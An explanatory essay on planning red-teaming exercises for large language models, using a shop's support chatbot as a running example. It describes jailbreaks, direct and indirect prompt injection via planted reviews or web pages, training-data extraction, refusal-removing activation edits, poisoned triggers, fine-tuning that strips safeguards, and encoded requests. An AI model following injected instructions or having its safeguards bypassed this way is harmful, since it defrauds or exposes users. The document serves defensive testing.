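# Turning a threat model into a red-teaming plan for large language models

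## What a threat model and a red-teaming plan contain

Red teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary, or as a user who runs into its failures, to find harms before others do. For a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to respond to what a person types, this mostly means choosing inputs that might make the model, or the product built around it, misbehave. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to the US military in the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations. Red teaming later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning.

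The term "red teaming" took on a broader meaning when it was applied to language models. A security red team plays an attacker, but a language model can also produce harmful text for someone who meant no harm. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for product teams, therefore recommends testers with benign as well as adversarial mindsets.

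A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the outputs. Verma and colleagues compare running one to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A benchmark measures failures that somebody has already thought of, while a red team looks for others. A red team can also tailor its attempts to the particular system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as its key advantage. Ten alarming transcripts prove that a failure can happen, but red teaming does not automatically measure how often it does.

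In practice, a threat model and a red-teaming plan overlap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that many of the tools run a stored set of prompts built around one fixed threat, so a team that downloads one also gets somebody else's threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the system is, who the actors are, what access and resources they have, what they want, and which harms count. CSET treats it as the core design choice of the exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and how to judge the results. CSET compares the exercise to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. A bank worried about burglars would give the testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone persuading an employee to open the door would give them personnel files, since carrying lockpicks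 would expose them.

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot that looks up orders, summarises product reviews and can issue refunds. Three people come to it.

| | Hostile journalist | Fraudster | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | The chat box, and patience to try many times | The chat box, several accounts, and product reviews that the chatbot will read | The chat box, one try, no knowledge of how such models fail |
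| Goal | An offensive or false statement to publish | A refund nobody owes, or other customers' data | A correct answer about a return |
| Harm | Damage to the shop's reputation | Lost money, a breach of privacy | A missed deadline after a wrong answer |
| Tests that follow | Many attempts, any one success counts | Attempts through chat and reviews, checked against the refund ledger | Plain questions, scored for how often the answer is wrong |

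The software is the same in all three columns. The journalist can discard a hundred good answers and keep one bad one, so the tests for her should allow many tries. The ordinary user asks once, so a tester who is skilled at tricking the model adds little there. CSET describes a real exercise of this second kind. It tested a general chatbot whose users, lacking legal training, might act on false legal advice and be fined.

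Changing the system also changes the tests. If the chatbot can't issue refunds, the fraudster has little to gain except customer data. If it can send email, it becomes an agent, a model that takes actions through tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's red team, reports that such privileges increase both the number of ways to attack a system and the damage an attack can do.

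Verma and colleagues sort adversaries' goals into four categories: confidentiality (stealing the model or its instructions), privacy (extracting personal data), integrity (causing harmful or wrong output) and availability (slowing or blocking the service). Checking a threat model against this list can reveal gaps. For example, a shop that has thought only about refunds and bad press may notice that it forgot a rival who wants to exhaust its computing budget.

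Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formally define a threat model for one kind of attack as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*). The rule *s* determines which responses count as undesirable (the harm), *D* is a probability distribution over the things attackers ask for (their goals), and *C* is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information (their access). Because *D* is a distribution, a team has to state which requests it expects to be common. Otherwise, it is unclear what population of attacks a result such as "12 per cent of attacks succeeded" describes.

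### Scope, actors and entry points

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into fifteen steps, from the decision to launch a red team to the follow-up after repairs. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a continually updated guide from a security community, has eight steps in much the same order. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) ask many of the same questions about published red-teaming exercises.

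The plan first defines the scope: which version of which system to test, how testers will reach it, and in what environment. The shop can test the bare model through a programming interface, or the finished chatbot with its filters, order database and refund function. If nobody decides, the testers will probably choose whichever is easier to reach, and their results may not apply to the system customers use. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a well-tested model from an outside supplier does not make the product around it secure. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the production route, so that they pass through the same filters. Testing on the live service is the most realistic option but also the riskiest, because the extra load can slow the service for customers and a system that learns from its inputs may learn from the attacks. The Japanese guide therefore advises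 the team to agree in advance on whom to call and when to halt if something breaks.

Next the team names the actors it will imitate and their entry points, the places where an actor can influence the system. For the shop, these include the chat box, the product reviews and the model's training data. How much an actor knows about the system depends on their position. The Japan AI Safety Institute pairs outsiders on the internet with black-box testing, in which the tester knows nothing about the system's internals, and allows white-box testing, in which the tester knows the design, where the attacker may be an insider. Verma and colleagues think tampering with training is more likely to come from insiders or state agencies, so a shop may reasonably leave it out if it records that decision. Teams that don't name actors and entry points are likely to test only the chat box and miss the reviews,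 which may be the fraudster's best way in.

### Attack categories and test cases

An attack category is a group of attacks that share an access level, a target or a mechanism, so that a team can plan for them together. Verma and colleagues sort attacks by access level, while Microsoft's red team uses an ontology that starts from the harm and works backward. The shop needs at least three categories.

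A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. For example, the journalist asks for an insulting joke as part of a piece of fiction, and the chatbot writes it. *Direct prompt injection* means typing instructions into the prompt to override the developer's, as when the fraudster tells the chatbot that a new refund policy has replaced the shop's own. *Indirect prompt injection* hides instructions in content the model reads, so that the model acts against its user. For example, the fraudster plants instructions in a product review, and the chatbot sends another customer to a false payment page when it summarises the reviews for them.

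The distinction between a jailbreak and a direct injection is not sharp. Verma and colleagues classify direct injection as a jailbreak because both require access only to the input box. A plan has to use one classification throughout, or two testers will log the same attack under different headings and the totals will be misleading.

Without categories, testers tend to concentrate on what they already know, and nobody can see the gaps. Fixing the categories too early also causes problems. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that defence teams who saw the risk taxonomy in advance strengthened the system against exactly those patterns. The red teamers then felt pressure to produce something new instead of testing the known weaknesses thoroughly. Microsoft's guide starts instead with an open-ended round, builds a list of harms from the results, and then gives testers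 that list, which stays open to additions.

A test case specifies the actor, entry point, goal, kind of attack and success criterion for one attempt. In a test case for the shop, a fraudster with an ordinary account might hide an indirect injection in a product review to send another customer to an outside payment page. The attempt succeeds if the chatbot displays the link. Testers can't try every possible attack, so they have to choose which to include. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends choosing those that are likely to succeed or would have a large impact, after discussion with people who know the business. OWASP AI Exchange adds that stock attack collections need tailoring to the product. It gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot, for which quoting a price may be unacceptable.

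Carelessly chosen test cases can make red-teaming measure the wrong thing. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. If a chatbot answered the harmless prompts, each answer would count as a successful attack even though the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

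The team must also decide who or what writes and runs the attacks. In *manual red teaming*, people devise them. For example, a former fraud investigator might spend a day trying to talk the chatbot into issuing a refund. In *automated red teaming*, a program or model generates, runs and often scores the attacks. A second language model might write a thousand variations on the investigator's best idea, with a classifier scoring the chatbot's replies.

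### Success criteria and the judge

A success criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether an attempt produced the harm. The judge is the person or model that applies it. The rule is easy to write for the fraudster's refund, because the ledger shows whether an unjustified payment was made. For the journalist, someone has to define what counts as offensive. If the team waits until it has the transcripts, it can stretch the definition to get the result it hoped for.

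A model's output also varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once can work on a later attempt. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants testers to set the number of repetitions together with the criterion. This number greatly affects the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, that meet the criterion. For example, 30 refunds from 100 attempts is a rate of 30 per cent per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method had a single scored try per goal and the other had 392, with any one success being enough. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², about 98 per cent. In their own experiment, they sent unmodified requests to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output more random.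 At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

Both ways of counting successes are useful, but it is a mistake to compare a figure from one with a figure from the other. The chance that at least one of many tries succeeds is the relevant figure for a journalist, while the success rate per try is closer to what an ordinary user encounters.

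Judges also make errors, and their error rates can differ between systems. Let α be the true share of attempts that cause harm. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real harms that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of harms and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless outputs on the first system, against 90 and 30 per cent on the second. A table of these scores would rank the first system as safer, although the two are equally safe. So a team ought to check its judge against human decisions separately for each system it compares. CSET found that over half of the evaluation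 tools it surveyed use AI judges, and that their documentation does not discuss how reliable the scores are.

### Coverage, budget and the stopping rule

A coverage criterion sets which parts of the threat model the team must test, and how heavily, before the plan counts as complete. People can phrase a request in endless ways, so the team can't test everything and must decide what to test only lightly. The shop might require some attempts on every pairing of actor and entry point, with the most on those that can move money. OWASP AI Exchange asks teams to define minimum coverage before testing starts and to list untested categories in the results, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". Without such a rule, the exercise ends when time or ideas run out, and a reader may assume the reviews are safe because the results don't mention them.

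The number of attempts a team needs depends on the claim it wants to make. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research group, calculates this number using a statistical result from 1983. If a system fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance that it survives *n* independent attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Pushing that chance below 5 per cent takes 299 attempts when *p* is 1 per cent and 2,995 when it is 0.1 per cent. Conversely, a team that sees no failures in 520 attempts can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on attempts of that kind is below 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

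The 299 required prompts must be independent, and prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides the count by 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, which is too few. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, reduce the count much further, because a hundred messages from one expert, each shaped by the last reply, count as one trial.

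That single trial can still provide strong evidence. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it failed against the shop's chatbot, that would be as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, in a test meant to distinguish a 0.1 per cent failure rate from a 0.05 per cent one. If the campaign broke 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence either way. These rates are illustrative, and a team can estimate the 90 per cent figure for a real campaign only by trying it on a model known to be unsafe, which costs money. Still, this is a good argument for spending part of the budget on skilled people and part on a large volume of prompts.

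The stopping rule sets how much testing to do before stopping. For jailbreaks, the shop could stop after 299 independently written attempts without a confirmed success, or at the first success, which it would send straight to repair. For the fraudster, it could require several complete campaigns, each with a new tester who starts from nothing. A team without such a rule can stop after one afternoon without a success, or continue until it finds something, and either habit distorts the result. Even a team that follows its rule can miss attacks, since real attackers have more time than the red team. The Japan AI Safety Institute states that the failure of every test attack does not guarantee that every real attack will fail.

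### The report and the regression tests

The report has to make clear whether a finding is an example of a harm or a measure of how often it occurs. Microsoft's guide recommends including the top issues, a link to the raw data, the endpoints tested and a plain statement that the examples do not measure how common a harm is. For any rate, Kaur recommends giving the exact number of failures, the exact number of trials and the unit they count. The published documentation for Claude 2, a 2023 model from the developer Anthropic, records harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response cannot be worked out from the published figures. Serious findings should not wait for the report, and the Japanese guide recommends sending urgent vulnerabilities to the people responsible before it is written.

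Each confirmed failure then becomes a regression test, a stored case that the team reruns after every change to check whether the fault has returned. The team must decide which findings to keep and what triggers a rerun. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, explains that ordinary release testing is not enough because the chatbot's behaviour can shift without any change to the shop's own code. The supplier may replace the model, or someone may edit the prompt template or the documents the chatbot consults. Zhou recommends keeping sets of reference questions and adversarial prompts for long-term use. The red team's findings then serve as a benchmark and share a benchmark's weakness, since a repair that blocks only the recorded wording will pass the stored test even though an attacker who paraphrases it can still get the refund. Each rerun therefore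 needs new variants alongside the old cases.

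## A taxonomy that sorts attacks by the access they need

The shop needs a list of attack categories before it can write test cases. Verma and colleagues sort attacks by the access an attacker needs, from typing into a chat box to altering a model's training data. Their paper is a systematization of knowledge (SoK), a review that organises a field's findings under one framework and assesses them. Eight of its ten authors work at Bloomberg, the financial information company. The preprint came out in 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the reviewed version in 2025.

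### Five entry points

The taxonomy has five numbered entry points, ordered from the finished application back to the training data. In the table, an application programming interface (API) lets a program send requests to the model without going through the application. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing an input.

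| Entry point | What an attacker can do there | Typical aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application input | Write prompts by hand | Harmful content, damage to a reputation |
| 2. Model API | Send requests by program, change generation settings | Copy the model, extract its training data |
| 3. In-context data | Plant text in documents or web pages the model reads, compromise its tools | Mislead the application, spread misinformation |
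| 4. Model internals | Change activations or the way the model reads and produces text | Control the output |
| 5. Training process | Poison data, alter the training, fine-tune the safety away | Lasting hidden control |

Verma and colleagues expect the necessary skill and resources to rise from 1 to 5. Anyone can type into a chat box, so a provider worried about a hostile journalist should care most about manual jailbreaks. Verma and colleagues mention in the text that people who label or rate training examples are another route for poisoned data, but leave them out of the diagram of entry points.

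An attacker's goal and entry point together determine the test. To test confidentiality, one of the four goals in the previous section, a tester at the chat box would try to talk the shop's bot into revealing its hidden instructions. At the API, a tester would try to reconstruct parts of the model from thousands of replies, which takes different skills and a different account. A rival could also attack availability through the chat box by using up the shop's quota with long requests.

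### The attack categories

The published taxonomy has four main categories (direct, infusion, inference and training attacks) and a separate discussion of compound systems. Jailbreaks are one kind of direct attack.

A manual jailbreak requires access only to the application's text box. Verma and colleagues explain many of these attacks with a hypothesis from Wei and colleagues (2023) that training gives a model competing objectives, to be helpful and to be harmless, and a prompt can set one against the other. Safety training also covers only some forms of input, so a harmful request in cipher may fall outside it. A tester therefore checks whether pressure to be helpful overrides a refusal, and whether the model still refuses when the same request takes a different form.

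If the chatbot has tools, the tester also checks what a prompt can make it do with them. Pelrine and colleagues (2023) attacked a fictional food delivery service built on GPT-4, where the model could look up menus, place orders and check whether a customer was due a refund. Simple prompts got the model to list its internal functions and then pass unchecked user text into a database query. The shop's chatbot has much the same design.

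Automated jailbreaks require access to the API and someone who can program. The tester must check the classifier that scores the replies as well as the target model. One automated method, ReNeLLM, uses GPT-4 for scoring, and Verma and colleagues point out that the method can only be as good as GPT-4 at recognising harm.

Inversion attacks, which also usually go through the API, try to recover training data, weights or hidden prompts. Nasr and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output training data, including personal information, with a simple repetitive request. OpenAI responded by banning such requests in its terms, but Nasr and colleagues argued that fixing one exploit does not remove the underlying weakness. Testers can look for the same kind of leak and try to reconstruct the system prompt. They can also try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Duan and colleagues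 (2024) found that methods for this often did little better than guessing, so the shop learns very little if such a test finds nothing.

Side-channel attacks exploit ordinary design choices. For example, developers remove duplicates from training data, partly to protect privacy. Whether one document is included then depends on whether another is, and an attacker can use this to infer what the training set contained. To check for this, a tester needs to know how the developer prepared the data.

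Infusion attacks, which include indirect prompt injection, reach the model through the material it reads. The attacker needs write access to a source the model will consult. In one demonstration, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the best films of 2022 and received a fraudulent link to a gift voucher, because a web page in the search results contained instructions in white text. A tester plants similar instructions in documents, worked examples or tool descriptions and checks whether the model follows them.

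Inference attacks require the weights, but not the computing power to retrain the model. The attacker changes the activations while the model is running. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and traced refusal in each to a single direction in the activations, which suggests an attacker may need to change very little. Anyone can try this on an open model, but only an insider or someone who has stolen the weights can try it on a closed one. A tester checks whether such changes remove refusals, and has to record them carefully because they leave no trace in the weights.

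Training attacks corrupt the training data or use the model's internals. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger word that unlocked harmful answers, but for a model with 13 billion parameters they had to corrupt about 5 per cent of the human feedback data. An outsider would struggle to plant that much, which suggests that insiders are the more likely attackers. Attacks through fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, need much less data. Zhan and colleagues (2023) got around GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples and reported a 95 per cent success rate. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safety. The tester searches for planted triggers where possible and compares refusals before and after any fine-tuning.

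Compound systems connect several models or tools, so an attacker may need access to only one of them. Cohen and colleagues (2024) built a worm for such systems, a prompt that spreads by making a model copy it into the model's output. A tester who examined each model separately would not see the worm spread, so the test has to follow one component's output into the next.

### Filing an attack under its highest access

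Many attacks have two phases that need different access. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, an attacker first corrupts the feedback data, and later anyone who knows the trigger word can type it into the chat box. Verma and colleagues classify an attack by the highest level of access it needs in either planning or execution, so this is a training attack.

The same rule applies to prompts that an attacker computes using a model's weights. If the attacker uses the target's own weights, the prompt is a training attack, even though it is delivered as text. If the attacker uses an open model as a stand-in and the prompt then works on a closed model, it is a direct attack. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm can therefore fall into either category. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this and classify such attacks by whether published experiments have shown that they transfer between models. This is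 a cautious way to classify published work, but it is little help to a tester who already has a prompt.

The rule works well for estimating who could invent an attack, but less well for estimating who could use it, because prompts are easy to copy. Verma and colleagues note that an attacker might publish such prompts, and a customer with a chat box could then send them. The shop would therefore be wrong to rule out training attacks just because its customers can't see the weights. It could record two access levels for each test case, one for devising the attack and one for carrying it out, and use the lower one to decide what to try in the chat box.

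Access also depends on what a provider sells or publishes. GPT-4's weights were secret, but its provider sold fine-tuning as a service, so a paying customer could attack at the level that Verma and colleagues associate with insiders and states. A higher level is not always harder to reach. A fraudster can post a product review more easily than he can program against an API, although in-context data, the level that includes such reviews, ranks higher. A team that treated the level numbers as a ranking of likelihood would underestimate the likelihood of attacks through reviews.

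Some attacks are hard to classify even with the rule. The taxonomy lists the poisoning of web data under both infusion and training. Both can be right, since a model may read a poisoned page while answering or may have learned from it months before, but the two need separate test cases. The taxonomy is more clearly inconsistent about compromised tools, which the discussion of function calling assigns to direct attacks and the table of capabilities puts with in-context data. In-context data fits better, because the attacker needs control over something the model consults. The shop's testers should all use the same category, whichever the shop chooses.

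### Sorting by access, risk or method

Other reviews sort attacks by risk (hate speech, misinformation, privacy leaks) or by method (manual or automated, jailbreak or data poisoning). Verma and colleagues think sorting by risk helps policymakers judge how ready a model is in each area, but does not show practitioners where in development a failure arose. They object that taxonomies based on method miss differences between attacks and lack a threat model. They argue that sorting by entry point shows what an adversary can do and where to concentrate the defence.

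In the earlier example, a product review makes the shop's chatbot send a customer to a fake payment page. Each ordering gives this finding a different label.

| Ordering | Label | What the label is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Fraud | A policymaker can compare fraud with privacy leaks or hate speech |
| Method | Handwritten injection | A tester knows what skills and tools to bring |
| Access | In-context data | A developer knows to repair the way the chatbot reads reviews |

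For developers, the example supports Verma and colleagues. The shop's engineers could not tell from the label "fraud" which component to repair, since the fraudster could also have used the chat box. Sorting by access also helps testers see which accounts and permissions to request. A policymaker would find it awkward, because fraud could appear under all five entry points and someone would have to combine the cases.

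Verma and colleagues sort attacks first by the access they need, and then by method and target, though they say the grouping is looser below the top level. They divide jailbreaks into manual and automated ones, for example, and use this division to advise on recruitment. The objection to sorting by method is therefore weaker than it looks. The taxonomy is probably usable because it places methods and targets under access.

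A more serious gap is harm without an attacker. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a return has the access of entry point 1 but isn't attacking anything, so he fits no category of attack. Verma and colleagues recognise that harm can arise without malicious intent and recommend a separate list of risks and rules for each domain, such as a rule against giving investment advice in finance. CSET starts from the risks and describes the system, its vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. Its example is an image editor that a malicious user prompts for non-consensual intimate imagery. The harm to the victim is clear from this description, but it includes little about access because the user needs no special access.

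So the shop needs at least two of the orderings. It can assign testers by access, then check the findings against a list of risks to see whether any have gone untested. Researchers crossed two orderings in a similar way in the Target by Technique matrix, which they used to audit attack benchmarks.

### A chatbot built on a rented model

Most companies don't train their own models. Suppose the shop rents one through an API, adds its own instructions, filters and order database, and fine-tunes the model on old support conversations. Verma and colleagues don't work through a case like this, so the division below is an inference from their tables of capabilities and goals.

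| Entry point | The shop can test | Only the provider can test | Risk the shop may have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Application input | Jailbreaks and direct injections against the finished chatbot | Changes to the underlying safety training | Phrasings that nobody tried |
| 2. Model API | Automated attacks through its own account | Leaks from the provider's data filters and design | Attackers who rent the same model to practise on |
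| 3. In-context data | Planted text in reviews, order records and tool descriptions | Search or tools that the provider runs | Outside content that changes after the test |
| 4. Model internals | Nothing, if the weights are closed | Activations and text processing | Tampering by the provider's staff |
| 5. Training process | Its own fine-tuning data and the tuned model's refusals | The original training and feedback data | Hidden triggers that the provider missed |

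The shop has the most control over in-context data, because it decides what the chatbot reads. It is also the only party that can test how the parts work together. The provider has never seen the refund function and can't know that a product review could trigger it.

The API needs testing even though customers never touch it. An attacker can pay to use the same model through the API, use a program to search for prompts that work, and type the best ones into the shop's chat box. The shop can run the same kind of search and then try the results on the finished chatbot, whose instructions and filters may stop some of them. It should read the provider's terms before it tries to extract training data, given how OpenAI reacted to Nasr and colleagues.

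The shop and the provider share responsibility for training. The shop can't inspect the provider's data, but its own fine-tuning might accidentally weaken the rented model's safety. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found that many of the harmless examples that did the most damage were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Support conversations often contain lists of steps, so the shop should run the same jailbreak tests on the model before and after tuning. This takes little extra work because it already has the prompts.

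Hidden triggers are the clearest case of a risk that the shop must accept. In a competition to find triggers planted in the feedback phase, one of the best entries compared how a compromised model and a clean one represented words internally. The shop can't do this because it sees only the model's text, and random prompting is unlikely to find a secret word. It can ask the provider what checks it ran and record the answer. It can also limit the damage by requiring an employee to approve every refund above a certain sum, so that a trigger that makes the chatbot request a large refund won't be enough to get it paid.

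### Advice on running the exercise

Verma and colleagues also distinguish taxonomy-guided (top-down) red teaming from taxonomy-free (bottom-up) red teaming. In a top-down exercise, experts probe each risk on a list. In a bottom-up exercise, testers attack first and identify the risks from the results. A top-down exercise is only as complete as its list, and a bottom-up exercise can miss a whole area that no tester thought of. Verma and colleagues favour a hybrid, since open attacks can reveal risks that existing lists omit. Microsoft's guide already takes this approach, with an open-ended round before the list of harms.

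Verma and colleagues also recommend combining manual and automated attacks. Journalists, ethicists or legal scholars can write prompts by hand without technical training, while automated attacks require programmers. The two groups tend to find different weaknesses. In the evidence they review, people produce more varied attacks, although newer automated methods narrow the gap. Several automated methods grew out of jailbreaks that hobbyists had shared online, so a red team should pass its manual testers' successful attacks to its programmers.

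Like OWASP AI Exchange, Verma and colleagues want tests to cover the whole application with every filter switched on. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) share this emphasis in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They credit red teaming of models' refusals with finding critical vulnerabilities, and they set out how to move from there towards the safety of the whole system. But if a filter blocks an attack during an end-to-end test, the shop doesn't learn whether the model behind it would have complied, and a later change to the filter could expose any weakness in the model. A second run against the model without filters would show whether it complies, provided that the report keeps the two results separate.

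Test conversations should also run over several turns. Many tests send one message and score one reply, but a fraudster can spend ten messages establishing a false story about a lost parcel. Verma and colleagues consider the lack of multi-turn testing a major gap in current practice.

They also want testers to record wrongful refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test but be useless. Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests because of a single alarming word, such as "explode" in a question about how to make a friend explode with laughter. A shop that tightens its filters after a red-teaming exercise might start turning away customers who ask how to kill weeds. The plan therefore needs some harmless test cases that resemble attacks, and the team should rerun them after every fix.

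### Decisions the taxonomy leaves to the team

Verma and colleagues do not prioritize the categories. They say that sorting by entry point lets practitioners concentrate on the most vulnerable points, but the taxonomy offers no method for identifying them. Their closing recommendations instead call for investigating all attack vectors across the model's life, which no team has the resources to do. A team would have to set priorities from its own circumstances, such as how much money each function can move and how many outsiders can write to each source.

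The taxonomy also doesn't specify how many tests to run. Five entry points and four goals make 20 combinations, 12 of which involve the three entry points closest to the shop. If the shop wanted Kaur's 299 independent attempts for each of those 12, it would need 3,588 attempts, and it would still be testing for slow replies as heavily as for stolen refunds. A single attempt per combination would take an afternoon but prove almost nothing.

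The paper also gives no pass mark. Its success rates come from experiments on different models with different goals, so the shop can't use them to decide what rate of successful attacks to tolerate from its own customers. The 95 per cent against GPT-4, for instance, comes from fine-tuning a 2023 model. On wrongful refusals, Verma and colleagues call for a balance between protection and usefulness, but the shop has to decide how many honest customers it will turn away to stop one fraudster.

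The taxonomy lists five entry points, so a team that has tested only the chat box can see four empty rows. But the taxonomy has no priorities, numbers or pass marks, and without them it can't provide a coverage criterion. It doesn't determine which rows a team may leave empty or how much testing is enough to fill one.

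## Working back from harm at Microsoft

A team using the entry-point taxonomy must still decide where to test hardest. Microsoft's AI red team decides by asking what damage a system could do and then looking for ways to cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), explains the method. By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* lists these as AI-powered apps and features (45 per cent), models (24 per cent), plugins (16 per cent) and copilots, or assistants built into other software (15 per cent). About three in four were therefore applications or parts of them, and the damage an application can do depends on what people use it for.

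### The five parts of an attack

The team describes every attack with the same five parts, which it calls its threat model ontology. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the parts with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

| Part | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or finished application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the red team imitates | A scammer |
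| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | An email with hidden instructions to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to separate instructions from the data they read |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks, and the scammer steals data or installs malware |

The phrase "tactics, techniques and procedures" comes from computer security. A tactic is a stage of an attack, such as finding out what software the target runs. A technique is a method of completing that stage, and a procedure is the list of steps someone else would need to repeat the technique. Where possible, the team takes its labels from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks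 on AI. ATLAS grew out of a list of security failures that Microsoft compiled with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

These five parts are enough to describe an attack but not to plan a test. They don't include a success criterion or a number of attempts, and the entry point appears only as a detail of the procedure. A team that adopts the ontology has to add these itself.

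### Starting from the impact

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the impact first, even though it comes last in an attack, and then working backwards through the paths that lead to it. They argue that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from attack strategies. Suppose a tester tries a clever way of disguising a request on the email assistant and gets an obscene poem that nobody else will see. If he had started from the theft of a customer's mail, he would have asked who can get text into the mailbox and soon thought of incoming email.

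Starting from the impact also makes elaborate attacks less important. Researchers have put much effort into gradient-based attacks, which use a model's weights to calculate an effective prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often worked as well in their operations, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests in the text but often complied when testers put the same requests in the picture. A tester who only needs to show that the harm is possible can use the easiest method, as a criminal would.

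The evidence for this approach is the team's own experience. Microsoft employees tested Microsoft products, chose which operations to publish, and did not compare their results with those of a team that started from attacks. The number of operations is also a little unclear. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report more than 100 in *PyRIT*, a paper from the same team, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report over 80 for October 2024. The two papers may count operations differently.

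The impacts are either security impacts, such as stolen data and unauthorised privileges, or safety impacts, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm. The actor may be benign, especially for safety impacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a user who deliberately gets round the safeguards from one who triggers a harmful answer by accident. They think the accident is probably worse, even if the answer is the same. One reason may be that the second user neither wanted nor expected the answer. They also criticise most safety research for assuming hostile intent. In one operation, their testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as a user in distress, for instance one who expressed thoughts of self-harm.

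Working back from harm fills a gap in the entry-point taxonomy, which had no category for a customer who gets a wrong answer. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to threat modelling, describes three common ways such accidents happen. People overestimate the system's intelligence, use its answers outside their intended context, or accept errors because the design makes them hard to spot.

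### Two operations, part by part

Bullwinkel and colleagues include five case studies. The two in the table have little in common except the form in which the team recorded them.

| Part | Picture generator | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that draws pictures from text | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | An average user | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Describe people without stating their gender, request each picture many times and label the results | Look for an outdated component, then upload a file that exploits it |
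| Weakness | Bias in the model | The component lets a user direct the server's requests to internal systems |
| Impact | Pictures that may reinforce gender stereotypes | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

The first operation had no adversary. One prompt described a secretary and a boss in a conference room without specifying their genders. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would have shown very little, because an unbiased generator would also draw that pair sometimes. The harm lies in how often the pair appears, so the success criterion has to be a rate. Someone must also choose a rate to compare it with, since an even split and the actual split in the workforce would lead to different conclusions.

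The video application is probably the paper's best example of why it helps to work backwards from harm. The fault was in ordinary software. An outdated video-handling component had a known type of flaw, server-side request forgery, that let an outsider reach systems behind the server. Updating the component fixed it. A team working through a list of jailbreaks would have had no reason to look there, but one that asked how an outsider might gain privileges would have examined every part that accepts a file.

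### Capability and deployment

Starting from impacts can produce a very long list. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten it by asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

Large models can often read text in an encoding such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can use the encoding to disguise a harmful request. A small model may not understand it, so testing that model with encoded attacks is probably a waste of time. The same applies to dangerous knowledge, so a small model with only a rudimentary grasp of chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons.

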